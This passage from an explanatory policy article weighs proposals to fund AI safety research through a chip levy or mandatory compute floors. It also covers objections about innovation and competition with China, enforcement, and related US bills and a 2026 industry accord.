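A government could instead tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on outside safety research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones raised this possibility at the end of a 2025 paper on how much to spend to reduce AI's existential risk. At Anthropic's rate of compute spending in the first half of 2026, a 1% levy would raise about $179 million a year from that company alone. That is more than twice the minimum annual budget of $84 million that Fist and colleagues recommend for CAISI.

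The tax would take the choice of projects away from the companies whose products the research might criticise. Nobody would need to classify work inside a company, though the body awarding the grants would still have to decide which proposals counted as safety research. Outside researchers might lack the access to the newest models that a company's own safety team has.

As with other earmarked taxes, a legislature could offset the revenue by cutting existing safety budgets or absorb it into general revenue. An independent fund would make both harder. Under the AI Futures Project's option, companies could donate compute to non-profits, which would give outside researchers resources without sending money through the treasury, but each company would choose which non-profits to support.

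### Objections and replies

The main objection is that slower AI progress could delay new medicines and economic growth, as Fist and colleagues warn. The AI Futures Project replies that its customer floor would let companies keep earning money from existing models. Fist and colleagues also argue that moving resources away from the riskiest research need not slow innovation overall, since wider use of existing AI has large benefits.

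The reply depends on whether customers can use 70% of a company's compute. Anthropic has more demand than it can meet, but it would still have to double the share of its compute that goes to paying and free users, which was about a third in early 2026. A company that couldn't find enough customers would have to leave chips idle or cut prices.

Critics also worry that American rules would help China. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by foreign governments, so faster American progress might give China more powerful models to steal. China might also choose to slow down if the United States did.

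If safety work has no side effects, Gan's equations imply a 15-month delay, which is longer than a one-year lead would cover. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the government could keep the full floors for only part of the period unless China accepted similar limits. The publication rule also gives Chinese companies access to whatever American safety teams release. This is partly why the AI Futures Project would not require US companies to publish all their AI research unless other countries did the same.

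Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce rules within the United States. An international agreement would need better ways to check compliance. They report that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical methods for verifying how others use AI compute.

A government could also misuse its power over AI companies. The AI Futures Project argues that compute floors are less open to this misuse than risk limits, because every company faces the same percentages and a false account is easier to prove than a biased judgement. But officials would still decide which code a company could keep secret and which customers counted as outsiders. Publishing those decisions and the reasons for them would make favouritism easier to spot.

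Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter account of their proposals, that they aren't certain the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the downsides, especially if the government regulates badly.

### Current bills and agreements

The rules and agreements that these proposals discuss set no minimum share of compute for safety research. In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to monitor their models, use independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research and doesn't specify whether it should come from compute used to serve customers or from capability research.

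Fist and colleagues describe three federal bills with transparency provisions. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover unreleased models that can speed up AI research, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers. None of these provisions reserves compute for safety, but Fist and colleagues do not discuss the FRONTIER Act's broader rules.

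They want companies to publish how they divide compute among training, other research and serving customers, but they don't think the law should require it. A mandatory minimum share for safety research would need a law requiring companies to report that division, at least to an auditor.
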